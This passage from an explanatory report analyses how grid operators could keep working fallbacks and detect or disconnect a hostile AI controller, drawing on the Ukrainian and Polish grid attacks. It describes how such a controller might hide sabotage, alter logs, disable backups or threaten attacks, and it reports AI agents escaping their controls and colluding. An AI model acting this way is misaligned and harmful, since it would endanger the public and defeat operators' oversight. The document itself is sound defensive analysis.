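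The Ukrainian case is the best evidence that people can keep electricity flowing for a long time after losing control software to an enemy. But distribution companies mainly switch lines and transformers. They do not have to match generation to demand every second, and the rest of the grid was still doing that. SANS and E-ISAC rated the effect on the country's power system as low.

### Poland's energy sites in 2025

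On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers tried to destroy control equipment at more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a large heat-and-power plant. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cybersecurity teams, grid companies lost contact with the farms and could not control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. At the plant, which heats the homes of almost half a million customers, security software blocked the destructive program and the heat stayed on.

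The attackers had enough access to interrupt generation at the farms. CERT Polska found that the Polish grid would have remained stable even if they had done so at all 30.

At a smaller heat-and-power plant serving 50,000 residents, the attackers briefly stopped the steam turbine and water treatment at about 7 am. Operators reset the controllers and reloaded saved copies of their programs, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. The recovery began at about 7:30, but the intruder stayed in the network until about 10:10, so staff spent more than two and a half hours repairing a system that the attacker could still reach. Resetting the controllers also erased their logs, which made the attack harder to investigate.

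### Intruders and a controller already in charge

The intruders in both countries had to break in, learn how unfamiliar equipment worked and act before anyone stopped them. An AI controller would already have access, would have learned how the grid behaves from its ordinary work, and would remain in place until somebody removed it. Its harmful commands would come from the usual account at the usual times, and it might write the logs that investigators would need.

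A hostile AI controller could also act much faster than people. The 2015 attack took about 20 people 45 minutes. Lee and Conway write that by the following year the attackers had software that could do the same work in 45 seconds.

Operators know where an AI controller is and what they have allowed it to command, so they can limit it in advance, an advantage they lack against an unknown intruder. CISA advises companies to plan for a control system that is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". The agency was referring to hacked systems, but the advice applies equally to a hostile AI controller.

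Fallback plans for ordinary breakdowns usually assume that:

- staff will notice the fault;
- they can withdraw the controller's access;
- their measurements are true;
- the backup is independent of the main system;
- separate failures will not happen at the same time.

A hostile controller could make any of these assumptions false.

### Noticing the fault

When an energy management system crashes, its screens freeze or an alarm sounds, but sabotage can look like an ordinary mistake. Staff at the smaller Polish plant first blamed contractors doing maintenance there, and CERT Polska treated the event as a possible attack because it knew about the other attacks. In Ukraine, the intruders appear to have been in the companies' networks for more than six months before they cut the power.

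Small losses are especially hard to see. Suppose a controller secretly adds 2 per cent to the daily cost of dispatch, while weather and demand make that cost vary by about 10 per cent from day to day. An average over *n* days varies by about 10/√*n* per cent. Staff need (2 × 10 / 2)² = 100 days of records before the extra 2 per cent is twice as large as this variation.

They could find it sooner by running a conventional solver alongside the AI, with the same demand and plants. Much of the variation would then cancel out. If the difference between the two normally varied by 3 per cent, (2 × 3 / 2)² = 9 days would be enough. The comparison works only if the solver gets its data from somewhere other than the AI.

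Missing reserves would not show up as a higher cost, and might even make the AI look cheaper. Staff can check whether the reserves exist by telephoning a plant without warning and asking its operators to raise output.

Lee and Conway suggest that staff who suspect the controller is hostile could stop planned maintenance and run the grid more cautiously until engineers have checked the equipment, rather than disconnecting the controller immediately. These steps would do little harm if the suspicion were wrong, so staff could take them on weaker evidence than they would need for disconnection.

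### Withdrawing the controller's access

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that a powerful AI system can't be shut down by unplugging one machine, because it runs across many computers. A grid operator only needs to cut the links between the model and its own equipment, which is easier than shutting the model down everywhere. But there may be more of these links than anyone remembers. A supplier might have a maintenance connection, or the AI might help run other software that can reach the same devices.

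The defence is to keep the links few and well documented, and to route them through one place where somebody can unplug a cable. The AI should not manage the accounts that staff would use to lock it out. SANS and E-ISAC recommend that companies rehearse separating their control systems from other networks and be able to shut off whole sections so that only manual operation remains.

Axios reports that under OpenAI's procedure for its own agents, staff pause a suspicious activity unless they identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. Waiting that long would be far too slow for a grid, since the Iberian cascade took less than half a minute. Relays with fixed limits would have to contain the harm until people could act.

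### Checking the measurements

Dispatchers, conventional solvers and the decision module in a Simplex system all depend on measurements. If every reading passes through the suspect controller, the state estimator's check for inconsistent readings offers little protection, because the readings could be consistent with each other and still be wrong.

Frequency is the easiest quantity to check, because it is normally almost the same across the grid and anyone can measure it at a wall socket. Checking power flows requires separate meters. A line cannot deliver more power than enters it, so if the control room shows 120 MW entering a line and an independent meter at the far end shows 150 MW leaving it, at least one of the figures is wrong.

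Staff can also visit substations to read voltages from local instruments and see whether breakers are open. If 20 crews each checked one substation an hour, they would need ten hours to visit 200. That is too slow for directing the grid, but dispatchers would learn which screens they could trust, and crews could visit the most heavily loaded substations first.

### Keeping the backup independent

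NATS had a backup for its flight-plan system, but it ran the same software and failed on the same flight plan. Engineers estimate the danger of such common-cause failures with a fraction *β*, the share of failures that also disable the backup. If each system has a probability *p* of failing in a given period, the chance of losing both is roughly:

*P*(both) = *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

If the controller and its backup each have a 1 per cent chance of failing (*p* = 1 per cent) and no failures have a shared cause (*β* = 0), the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. If a tenth of failures have a shared cause, it rises to about 1 in 900. This calculation assumes that failures are accidental, so it underestimates the risk from a hostile controller. A controller that could reach the backup might disable it first, and *β* would then be close to 1.

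The shared cause may lie outside the company. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, their survey of advanced AI in critical infrastructure, that otherwise unconnected organisations can depend on the same models, cloud services and updates.

Buying from separate suppliers offers limited protection. The three Ukrainian companies used control software from three different suppliers, and the intruders learned to operate all of it. Lee and Conway still regard variety as a defence, because it forces attackers to adapt to each site, whereas common software lets one attack spread to many. But variety mostly slows attackers down, and an AI controller might have years to adapt.

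Disconnection from the network is a stronger defence. Anyone changing the settings of a relay with no network connection must visit the substation, whereas the attackers in Poland disabled networked protective relays in two cases. However, engineers must then travel to each relay to update its settings. They must also check any settings that an AI agent chose, since taking the relay off the network would preserve a mistake or sabotage.

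### Failures at the same time

Grid operators normally plan to survive the failure of any one component. In a network with 1,000 components, that means studying 1,000 cases. There are 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible sets of three, so engineers study only the combinations they consider likely. A hostile controller could cause an unlikely combination of failures on a cold evening when demand is high.

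A grid operator can defend itself by limiting how much power any one controller can disconnect. If the grid has enough reserve to survive the sudden loss of 1,800 MW, no AI should be able to switch off more than that. The limit has to apply to the model as well as to each company using it. Fifty companies that each let the same model control 200 MW of batteries would together give it control of 10,000 MW.

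SANS and E-ISAC also recommend that operators be able to run the grid as separate islands and restore them one at a time. An island with its own generators and trusted controls could supply a hospital while engineers checked the rest of the network. The island would have less reserve capacity than the full grid, so some of its customers might have to stay disconnected.

### Backups written by AI

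AI agents can now rebuild large conventional programs in days or months, so an operator that has scrapped its dispatch software could get a replacement much sooner than before. But if the suspect controller or another copy of the same model writes the replacement, the operator is still trusting the system it wanted to remove, and the code could contain a flaw that ordinary tests would not reveal.

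Checking a program's answers is easier than checking its code. For a simple dispatch problem, a short human-written program could confirm that total output equals demand and that every plant and line is within its limits. It could also check that no expensive plant is running while a cheaper one has usable power to spare. In the three-plant example, a dispatcher could check the fallback's answers by hand.

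The checking program would have to examine every answer during operation, because a hidden flaw might not appear until months after the trials. The backup should also run on an isolated computer that can send out only a list of setpoints, so that it has no other way to affect the grid. Unit commitment is harder to check, since a schedule can satisfy every rule and still cost more than necessary, but an operator could tolerate the extra cost for a while.

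An old program written by people may not be independent of an AI that has been maintaining it. SANS and E-ISAC advise companies to lock away trusted copies of their control logic, settings and device software. They also suggest copying some control-room systems every 6 to 12 months to record their normal state. The intruders in the Ukrainian case had access for more than six months, so a recent copy might not have been clean.

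If an AI has maintained a program for three years, the newest copy it could not have altered is three years old. On a grid that replaces 5 per cent of its lines and plants each year, that copy would be out of date for about 14 per cent of them (1 − 0.95³). Engineers could correct the network data faster than they could write a new program, if someone other than the AI had recorded the changes.

### An AI from another developer

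The Pentagon replaced Claude with models from other developers, and an infrastructure operator might do the same. Another AI could instruct thousands of batteries, which is too many for dispatchers to handle, or read free-text notes, which a conventional solver can't do. But the operator would have to consider whether the new AI had the same fault as the first or would cooperate with it.

Models from different developers made similar choices in the simulated freight market, and developers train their models on much of the same text with similar methods. A flaw that made one model hostile might therefore exist in another, although different safety training could remove it.

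There is less evidence about cooperation between AI systems. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes imagined scenarios in which a smart grid's AI agents come to collude over energy prices without explicit agreement, or develop ways of communicating that nobody designed. The agents in these scenarios need not be hostile. Axios has reported a real incident in which AI agents escaped their intended controls and worked together to compromise the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That incident makes cooperation between copies or related models a practical concern, but it does not settle whether models from rival developers would work together against their operators.

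A cautious operator would give the second AI less authority than the first had. Thapa and colleagues describe "bounded deployment", in which an AI has limited permissions and connections, people approve important actions, and staff can undo what it does. The operator should also prevent the second AI from reading messages or files left by the first.

Checking a random sample of an AI's work suits paperwork better than grid control. If a new AI made mistakes on 1 per cent of customs forms, staff who checked 300 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one faulty form. They could then hold back the rest. On a grid, a single bad command could do harm before anyone sampled it, so a conventional program would have to check each command before it took effect.

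### What sabotage would cost the AI

An AI that wrecked the grid would put its own power and chip supplies at risk. Destroying transformers would be a particular problem for it, because new data centres need them too and replacing the destroyed ones would lengthen the wait. Tuddenham cites a Johns Hopkins University study in which data centres account for up to two-thirds of the projected American shortage of grid equipment. The AI would have less reason to hold back if its data centres had their own power plants, or if it could confine the damage to regions where it has no computers.

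The AI might also threaten an attack instead of carrying one out. Suppose people expect the attack to cost $10 billion, while meeting the AI's demand would cost $500 million. Judging by those sums alone, they would give in if they thought the AI was more than 5 per cent likely to carry out the threat. The AI would not have to damage anything, but the threat would reveal that it was hostile and give staff a reason to disconnect it at once.

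A substitute controller makes some of the AI's threats much weaker. If it reduced the cost of the AI stopping work to $100 million, people would do better to refuse a $500 million demand, even if they were certain that the AI would carry out the threat. But a substitute would not reduce the cost if the AI burned out transformers. To resist that threat, the operator would need spare transformers, and relays that the AI could not reach.

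## Why a replacement that works today may not work later

A fallback can also stop working without any sabotage. Suppose a grid operator keeps its old dispatch solver and its trained dispatchers when it installs an AI controller. If the AI works well for ten years, nobody needs the solver, and the operator has a reason to spend less on it in every budget. When the operator wants to disconnect the AI, the solver may have the wrong data, no supplier and no one who remembers how to use it, and the grid may have outgrown it.

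### Out-of-date data, software and skills

A conventional solver uses the network data in its own files. If engineers lower a damaged line's limit from 300 to 200 MW but enter the change only in the AI's data, the solver may still schedule 300 MW on that line.

Simpler methods need fresh statistics too. In 2023 Britain's grid operator calculated how much power to hold in reserve only twice a year, when the clocks changed, according to National Grid ESO's *NIA Project Annual Progress Report Document* (2023). It was developing a machine-learning model to make the calculation continuously. If an operator adopted such a model and stopped doing the old calculation, the last result would soon be out of date as wind farms were added and the mix of power plants changed. The British team also wrote code to detect when the model's data had drifted from the data it was trained on. An unused fallback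 needs a similar check, because it has no daily users to notice odd answers.

The easiest check is to run the fallback every day without letting it control anything. Engineers often test new AI models this way, which they call shadow mode, and the British operator planned to do so. Once the AI takes over, the old program could run in shadow mode instead. Comparing its outputs with the AI's would expose a missing power plant or a wrong line limit in the old program's data within days, and would also help reveal a hostile controller.

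Even with correct data, the solver needs a computer that can run it and someone to repair it. Software companies stop supporting old products after most customers have moved on, and operators have little reason to pay for two systems indefinitely. In November 2025 NESO was moving the British control room's instructions to wind farms from its older systems to the conventional platform that runs bulk dispatch. This did not make Britain dependent on AI, but an operator could retire its last conventional program in the same routine way.

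Some control devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to specify in the contract when they can turn the AI features off, and to ask whether the product can run on site without the supplier's cloud. A buyer can insist on these terms more easily before signing than after ten years of use.

The same agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they would need if it failed. In the control room with five desks and 30 dispatchers, if one shift of five practises without the AI each year, it takes six years for everyone to have one turn. If three of the original dispatchers leave each year, only 12 are left by then, and most of the replacements have worked without the AI once or never.

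Managers can also cut the staff that a fallback depends on. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) gives the example of a financial firm that adds an AI assistant to its customer service. The firm is safe as long as its contact centre has enough people to take every call if the assistant fails. But the assistant makes those people look unnecessary, so the firm may let too many of them go without any immediate problem.

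### Using up the operating margin

A fallback in perfect condition can still fail if the AI has changed how the grid runs. Better forecasts let an operator use capacity that it used to hold in reserve, which is often the reason for buying them. A simpler fallback system needs that capacity to be in reserve again.

The British model recommended an average of 380 MW less upward reserve (spare power for times when supply falls short) than the twice-yearly calculation. This was only a possible saving, because the model's shadow trial had not yet begun. NESO's *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting* lists the project as complete in March 2024 and says that without new models, the operator expected to need larger reserves as weather made supply and demand less certain.

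MISO, which runs the grid in much of the American Midwest, already uses machine learning to help decide how much reserve it needs. *Dynamic Reserve* (Ghesmati, Tsai and Wang, 2026) describes models that forecast the combined uncertainty from demand, wind and solar output, plant failures, trade with neighbouring grids and network limits. MISO then raises or lowers its requirement for short-term reserve, which covers surprises between 30 minutes and three hours ahead. According to MISO, the prediction model runs in a commercial cloud and rates the risk as low, medium or high.

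These models do not always reduce the margin. ESIG's *Operationalizing Uncertainty* reports that the variable requirements helped MISO get power plants ready before a winter storm. MRO (2026) lists four kinds of reserve that MISO is making variable, and the reserve for the sudden loss of the largest generating unit is not among them. MISO therefore seems to be keeping a fixed rule for the failure that would do the most immediate harm.

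If MISO had to disconnect its models, it could go back to fixed reserve requirements. These would have to be high enough for uncertain days all year round, so MISO would pay for reserve it did not need on calm days. But this works only if the plants that would supply the reserve still exist. If lower average reserves had led owners to close 1,000 MW of rarely used plants, MISO could not replace that capacity the same day.

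Operators can also use up margin on power lines. A line heats up and sags as it carries more current, so its fixed rating assumes warm weather and little wind. Dynamic line rating uses sensors and weather data to calculate how much the line can carry at a given moment. T&D World's *One Year Later*, written by employees of the Minnesota utility Great River Energy and its sensor supplier, describes a line with a fixed summer rating of 142 megavolt-amperes (MVA, roughly equivalent to megawatts). In the summer of 2024, its wires could carry an average of 211 MVA, but other equipment on the circuit limited it to 173 MVA, which was 31 MVA above the fixed rating.

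If Great River Energy lost the dynamic ratings while the line was carrying 173 MVA, it would have to reduce the flow by 31 MVA, or 18 per cent. Dispatchers could do that by raising the output of a plant at the receiving end, if one was running below its maximum. Even the old rating was not always safe, because the dynamic rating was slightly below it for 2 to 3 per cent of the time, usually when there was little wind or the day was hotter than expected.

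Other utilities report smaller gains. National Grid expected an average of 20 to 30 per cent more capacity on four American lines, according to Latitude Media's *Behind the scenes of the country's largest dynamic line rating deployment*. In Britain it has gained an average of 8 per cent and plans to cover 39 circuits by 2028, according to Electricity Forum's *National Grid expands dynamic line ratings to unlock existing overhead T&D capacity*. These systems can work with sensors and ordinary heat equations, but they are still good evidence that operators use spare capacity once they can measure it, with or without AI.

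Idaho National Laboratory's *Dynamic Line Rating (DLR)* cautions that DLR does not replace transmission upgrades that a grid needs. An operator might still postpone a new line for five years because dynamic ratings let the old one carry more. If it then lost those ratings, it would be short of capacity until the new line was built.

### Demand that outgrows the fallback

Growth can make a fallback inadequate although nothing in it has changed. Suppose the fallback can serve 900 MW, like the one in the three-plant example, and peak demand is 800 MW and grows by 5 per cent a year. The fallback falls short after *t* years, where:

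800 × 1.05<sup>*t*</sup> = 900

*t* = ln(900/800) / ln(1.05) = 2.4 years

| Years from now | Peak demand | Demand the fallback cannot serve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 MW | None |
| 1 | 840 MW | None |
| 2 | 882 MW | None |
| 3 | 926 MW | 26 MW |
| 4 | 972 MW | 72 MW |
| 5 | 1,021 MW | 121 MW |

The AI controller can use all 1,100 MW of the three plants' capacity, so it does not run short for 6.5 years. For about the last four of those years, the fallback is too small, but the grid works normally and nobody has an everyday reason to notice. A successful exercise in the first year would not be evidence that the fallback is still large enough in the fourth.

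How long the fallback lasts depends heavily on how fast demand grows. It lasts 5.9 years if demand grows by 2 per cent a year, and 1.2 years at 10 per cent. Neglect shortens that time. If out-of-date network studies force engineers to lower the fallback's limit by 2 per cent a year while demand grows by 5 per cent, the fallback falls short after 1.7 years.

The operator can fix this if it notices. If a new network study raised the fallback's limit to 1,050 MW, as in the three-plant example, the fallback would be sufficient for 5.6 years from the start. The first shortages also occur only at peak demand, so the operator could pay a large customer, such as a data centre, to stop using power for a few hours if the AI is disconnected. The best time to arrange this is when the customer applies for a connection. The operator could also check then whether both the AI and the fallback could still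 serve everyone.

Growth can be much faster outside electricity, as UPS found when its customs work outgrew its staff within six months.

### The argument of *Takeover Not Required*

MIRI, an institute that wants developers to stop before AI becomes too powerful to control, published *Takeover Not Required* as the opinion of a single author. The essay argues that AI systems won't need to seize important infrastructure, because people will hand it over and then find it too costly to take back. Its reasoning has four steps:

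1. Organisations adopt AI because it saves money or lives, and they choose the most capable system they can get.
2. Those that check its decisions less can do more with it, so they outcompete the careful ones.
3. People build new services that assume the AI is there, much as architects assume that a building will have electricity.
4. Each improvement raises the cost of removing the AI, while experts go on disagreeing about whether it is dangerous.

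The essay illustrates the second step with two investment firms that have equally good AI. One employs a team to understand each recommended trade before making it, while the other makes the trades without reviewing them. If the AI is better than human traders, the second firm makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day and earns far more.

In an example of the fourth step, a hospital uses AI to go from saving 100 lives a week to saving 200. Removing the AI would then mean letting 100 more patients die each week, although saving 100 a week was acceptable a short time before.

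The essay also suggests that people would probably not agree on a shutdown in time. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the American government considered cutting off electricity across the country for two minutes in his honour. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, so President Hoover instead asked Americans to dim their lights for one minute.

The growth example supports the fourth step. In its fifth year, disconnecting the AI would leave 121 MW of demand without supply, even though the fallback still works as well as it did on the first day. The hospital example may be too optimistic, since it assumes the hospital could still save 100 lives a week without AI. If experienced staff had left, it might save only 70.

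The second step is less convincing for power grids. An investment firm can lose clients to a rival that checks its AI less, but a household in California can't switch to another grid operator. A careful grid operator may cost its customers more, and regulators may press it to save money, but it will not go out of business. Battery traders and freight brokers face rivals, so they are likely to give up their fallbacks sooner, as C.H. Robinson may already have done.

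The essay's examples of shutdown also require millions of people to agree, but a grid operator that distrusts one controller can disconnect it on its own authority. That decision becomes a national argument only if the fallback is so poor that disconnecting the AI would cause a long blackout.

### What slows the handover

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these used simple statistical methods that were decades old.

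Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of the delay in adoption to safety. A complicated model can pass its tests and then fail in use, as happened with a program for predicting sepsis in hospital patients. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. The program looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption in such settings to stay slow because of regulation and the need to learn from real use in small steps.

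Evidence from the electricity industry partly supports them. Engineers have studied dynamic line ratings since the early 1990s, and most American utilities still do not use them. Britain's reserve project began in May 2021 and had not reached its shadow trial two years later. CISA and ASD's ACSC also say that much industrial equipment is old and lacks standard data formats, which makes it hard to connect to AI.

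But the argument is weaker where delay costs money and mistakes are tolerable. Alibaba and UPS both handed large amounts of routine work to AI in the year the essay appeared. MISO's use of machine learning to set reserves shows that AI can affect grid operations without directly controlling circuit breakers.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that adoption is slow in safety-critical work but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact. *Lab vs. Life* mentions the suggestion that an AI which becomes extremely good at some tasks could develop general skills and then need much less practice at others. If so, AI could enter control rooms after far fewer years of supervised trials. Even then, as Cotra and Narayanan discuss in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, people may not want to be guinea pigs while a system's faults come to light.

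Slow adoption does not preserve a fallback. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of electricity. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from it, and did so only after owners had redesigned them around production lines. A factory rebuilt this way could not easily go back to running every machine from one steam engine. If a grid takes 20 years to adopt AI, there is more time to test fallbacks, but most of the dispatchers who worked without AI will have retired by the end.

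Rules could protect fallbacks more directly. In voluntary guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that every process using AI be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and that operators decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before they switch. They also advise against letting AI control equipment without a person involved, and consider language models almost certainly unfit to make safety decisions.

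The European Union's AI Act is binding and classes AI used as a safety component in electricity supply as high-risk. Mushkani notes that the Act requires that people be able to bring a high-risk system to a safe stop. However, according to Shelby, negotiators provisionally agreed in May 2026 to delay the main duties for such uses until December 2027. A safe stop also doesn't provide a fallback, because there may be nobody to choose the next setpoints once the controller has stopped.

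Personal liability might help. In British finance, a named senior manager is accountable for each important service, and Shelby argues that this accountability includes being able to describe the fallback for any critical AI. A similar rule for grids would give one person a strong reason to defend the standby budget. It could also make that person slower to use the fallback, because they would certainly have to explain a blackout caused by disconnecting a suspect controller but might never have to explain a decision to wait.

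### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

Shelby's framework gives British and European financial firms a way to find weak fallbacks before they need them. A firm lists the AI behind each important service, then judges how critical each use is and how easily the firm could manage without it. A use is *substitutable* if the firm could switch to another model or provider with reasonable effort. It is *degradable* if the service could continue in a reduced form, with a rules-based program or manual work, and *irreducible* if the service would stop.

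These judgements produce four tiers, which apply to infrastructure without much change:

| Tier | Shelby's description | Infrastructure example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Critical and irreducible | An AI chooses the output of power plants, and the operator has scrapped its dispatch solver |
| 2 | Critical, but degradable or substitutable | The same AI, with a solver and dispatchers ready to take over |
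| 3 | Less critical and irreducible | An AI finds small energy savings that no other program can find |
| 4 | Less critical and substitutable | An AI sorts drone photographs of trees near power lines |

A grid operator can slip from tier 2 to tier 1 without buying any new AI if it lets the solver's data go out of date or stops replacing dispatchers who retire. Shelby argues that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control", and calls the fallback "fictional" once the manual process no longer exists or has deteriorated.

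British financial firms must already set an impact tolerance for each important service, which is the most disruption the service can bear. This is close to *T*<sub>intolerable</sub>, but regulators can enforce it. Shelby wants the tolerance to cover wrong answers as well as interruptions, because an AI whose accuracy is declining still responds on time. A grid operator might decide to switch to the fallback if the AI's demand forecasts are off by more than 5 per cent on three days in a week.

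Shelby also recommends adding up everything that depends on one AI provider. A utility might use the same provider's model to read alarms, forecast demand and review maintenance requests. The utility could manage without any one of these for a day, but losing all three at once would be much harder. An exercise that turned off one tool at a time would not show how much harder.

The framework sorts controllers into tiers, and Shelby's worked cases are invented. The framework does not quantify how hard an AI is to replace, which Shelby leaves to later work, so two managers could place the same controller in different tiers. An exercise would be the best way to settle the disagreement.

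### Running for 72 hours without AI

One proposal is that institutions such as power companies, hospitals and chemical plants should show they can run for 72 hours without AI. This exercise would include three evening peaks and three nights. In the control room with five desks, six 12-hour shifts would also give each of the 30 dispatchers one shift without AI.

Four measures would make the results comparable from year to year:

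- **Time to stable control.** This runs from the disconnection of the AI until frequency, voltage and line flows have stayed within their limits for, say, half an hour.
- **Share of demand served.** The average can hide a serious shortage. If the fallback serves everyone for 66 hours and 88 per cent of demand for the other six, the average is still 99 per cent, so the operator should report the lowest figure too.
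- **Duration sustained.** This is how long staff kept going before they needed the AI, or help they could not count on in a real emergency.
- **Date of the last full exercise.** The record should also list which AI tools were off and which staff took part.

North American grid operators already have to test something similar. NERC's *Loss of Control Center Functionality*, a mandatory standard approved by the American energy regulator FERC, applies to organisations that balance the grid, run transmission lines or oversee regional reliability. Each must have a backup for its control centre and test it every year.

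| Measure | NERC's requirement for a backup control centre | A 72-hour exercise without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stable control | Backup fully working within two hours | Measured from the moment the AI is off |
| Share of demand served | No figure, but the backup must allow the operator to meet reliability standards | Average and lowest share |
| Duration | At least two continuous hours in the annual test | 72 hours |
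| Last full exercise | Within the past year | Date, tools turned off and staff involved |

The standard deals well with some of the ways a backup can stop working over time. Operators must have a process for keeping the backup consistent with the main control centre, and must update their plans within 60 days of a relevant change. A test of less than half an hour counts as a violation at the most severe level.

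However, NERC wrote the standard for the loss of a control centre, for example in a fire. The main centre and the backup must not depend on each other, but both can depend on the same AI model. An operator could move its staff to the backup building, run the same AI there for two hours and pass the test. The standard also does not cover companies that only manage batteries, or require a third system while the main centre or the backup is out of action.

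NERC could close the largest gap by requiring operators to turn off their AI controllers during the annual test. The two-hour test would still be too short to reveal much about the effects of tired staff or outdated forecasts. North American dispatchers already handle failures of control-room software without cutting off customers, and those failures typically last about an hour.

Even a 72-hour fallback may be too short if the controller is hostile. Mushkani's proposal for city services would let duty engineers stop an automated system for up to four hours, a city official for up to 72 hours and a civic board for up to 30 days. A 72-hour fallback would last through the first two stops but not through a 30-day stop by the board. Likewise, an operator who plans to install a new solver within six weeks needs a fallback that lasts six weeks.

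A long exercise is expensive and takes up scarce staff time. In the three-plant example, the fallback costs up to $5,000 an hour more than the AI while it can still serve everyone, so a 72-hour exercise could cost up to $360,000 extra. The British team that built the reserve model found control-room staff too busy to attend meetings about it, and eventually relied on one engineer who worked a control-room shift each week.

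An exercise on a live grid could also cause a blackout. Operators could start with a simulator, then try one region on a mild day with the AI ready to take back control. But a mild day doesn't test whether the fallback can meet peak demand. If demand is 700 MW during the exercise and 1,021 MW at the winter peak, the exercise could succeed even though the fallback can serve only 88 per cent of the peak. Operators would have to simulate the peak separately to discover the shortfall.

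No grid operator appears to have published the results of a multi-day exercise without its AI tools. The emergencies in Ukraine and Australia are more informative than any published drill, but neither involved the loss of an AI controller. Regulators could begin to fill this gap at little cost. New York's commission, for instance, could add the four measures to its existing reports on AI for each use that controls equipment.
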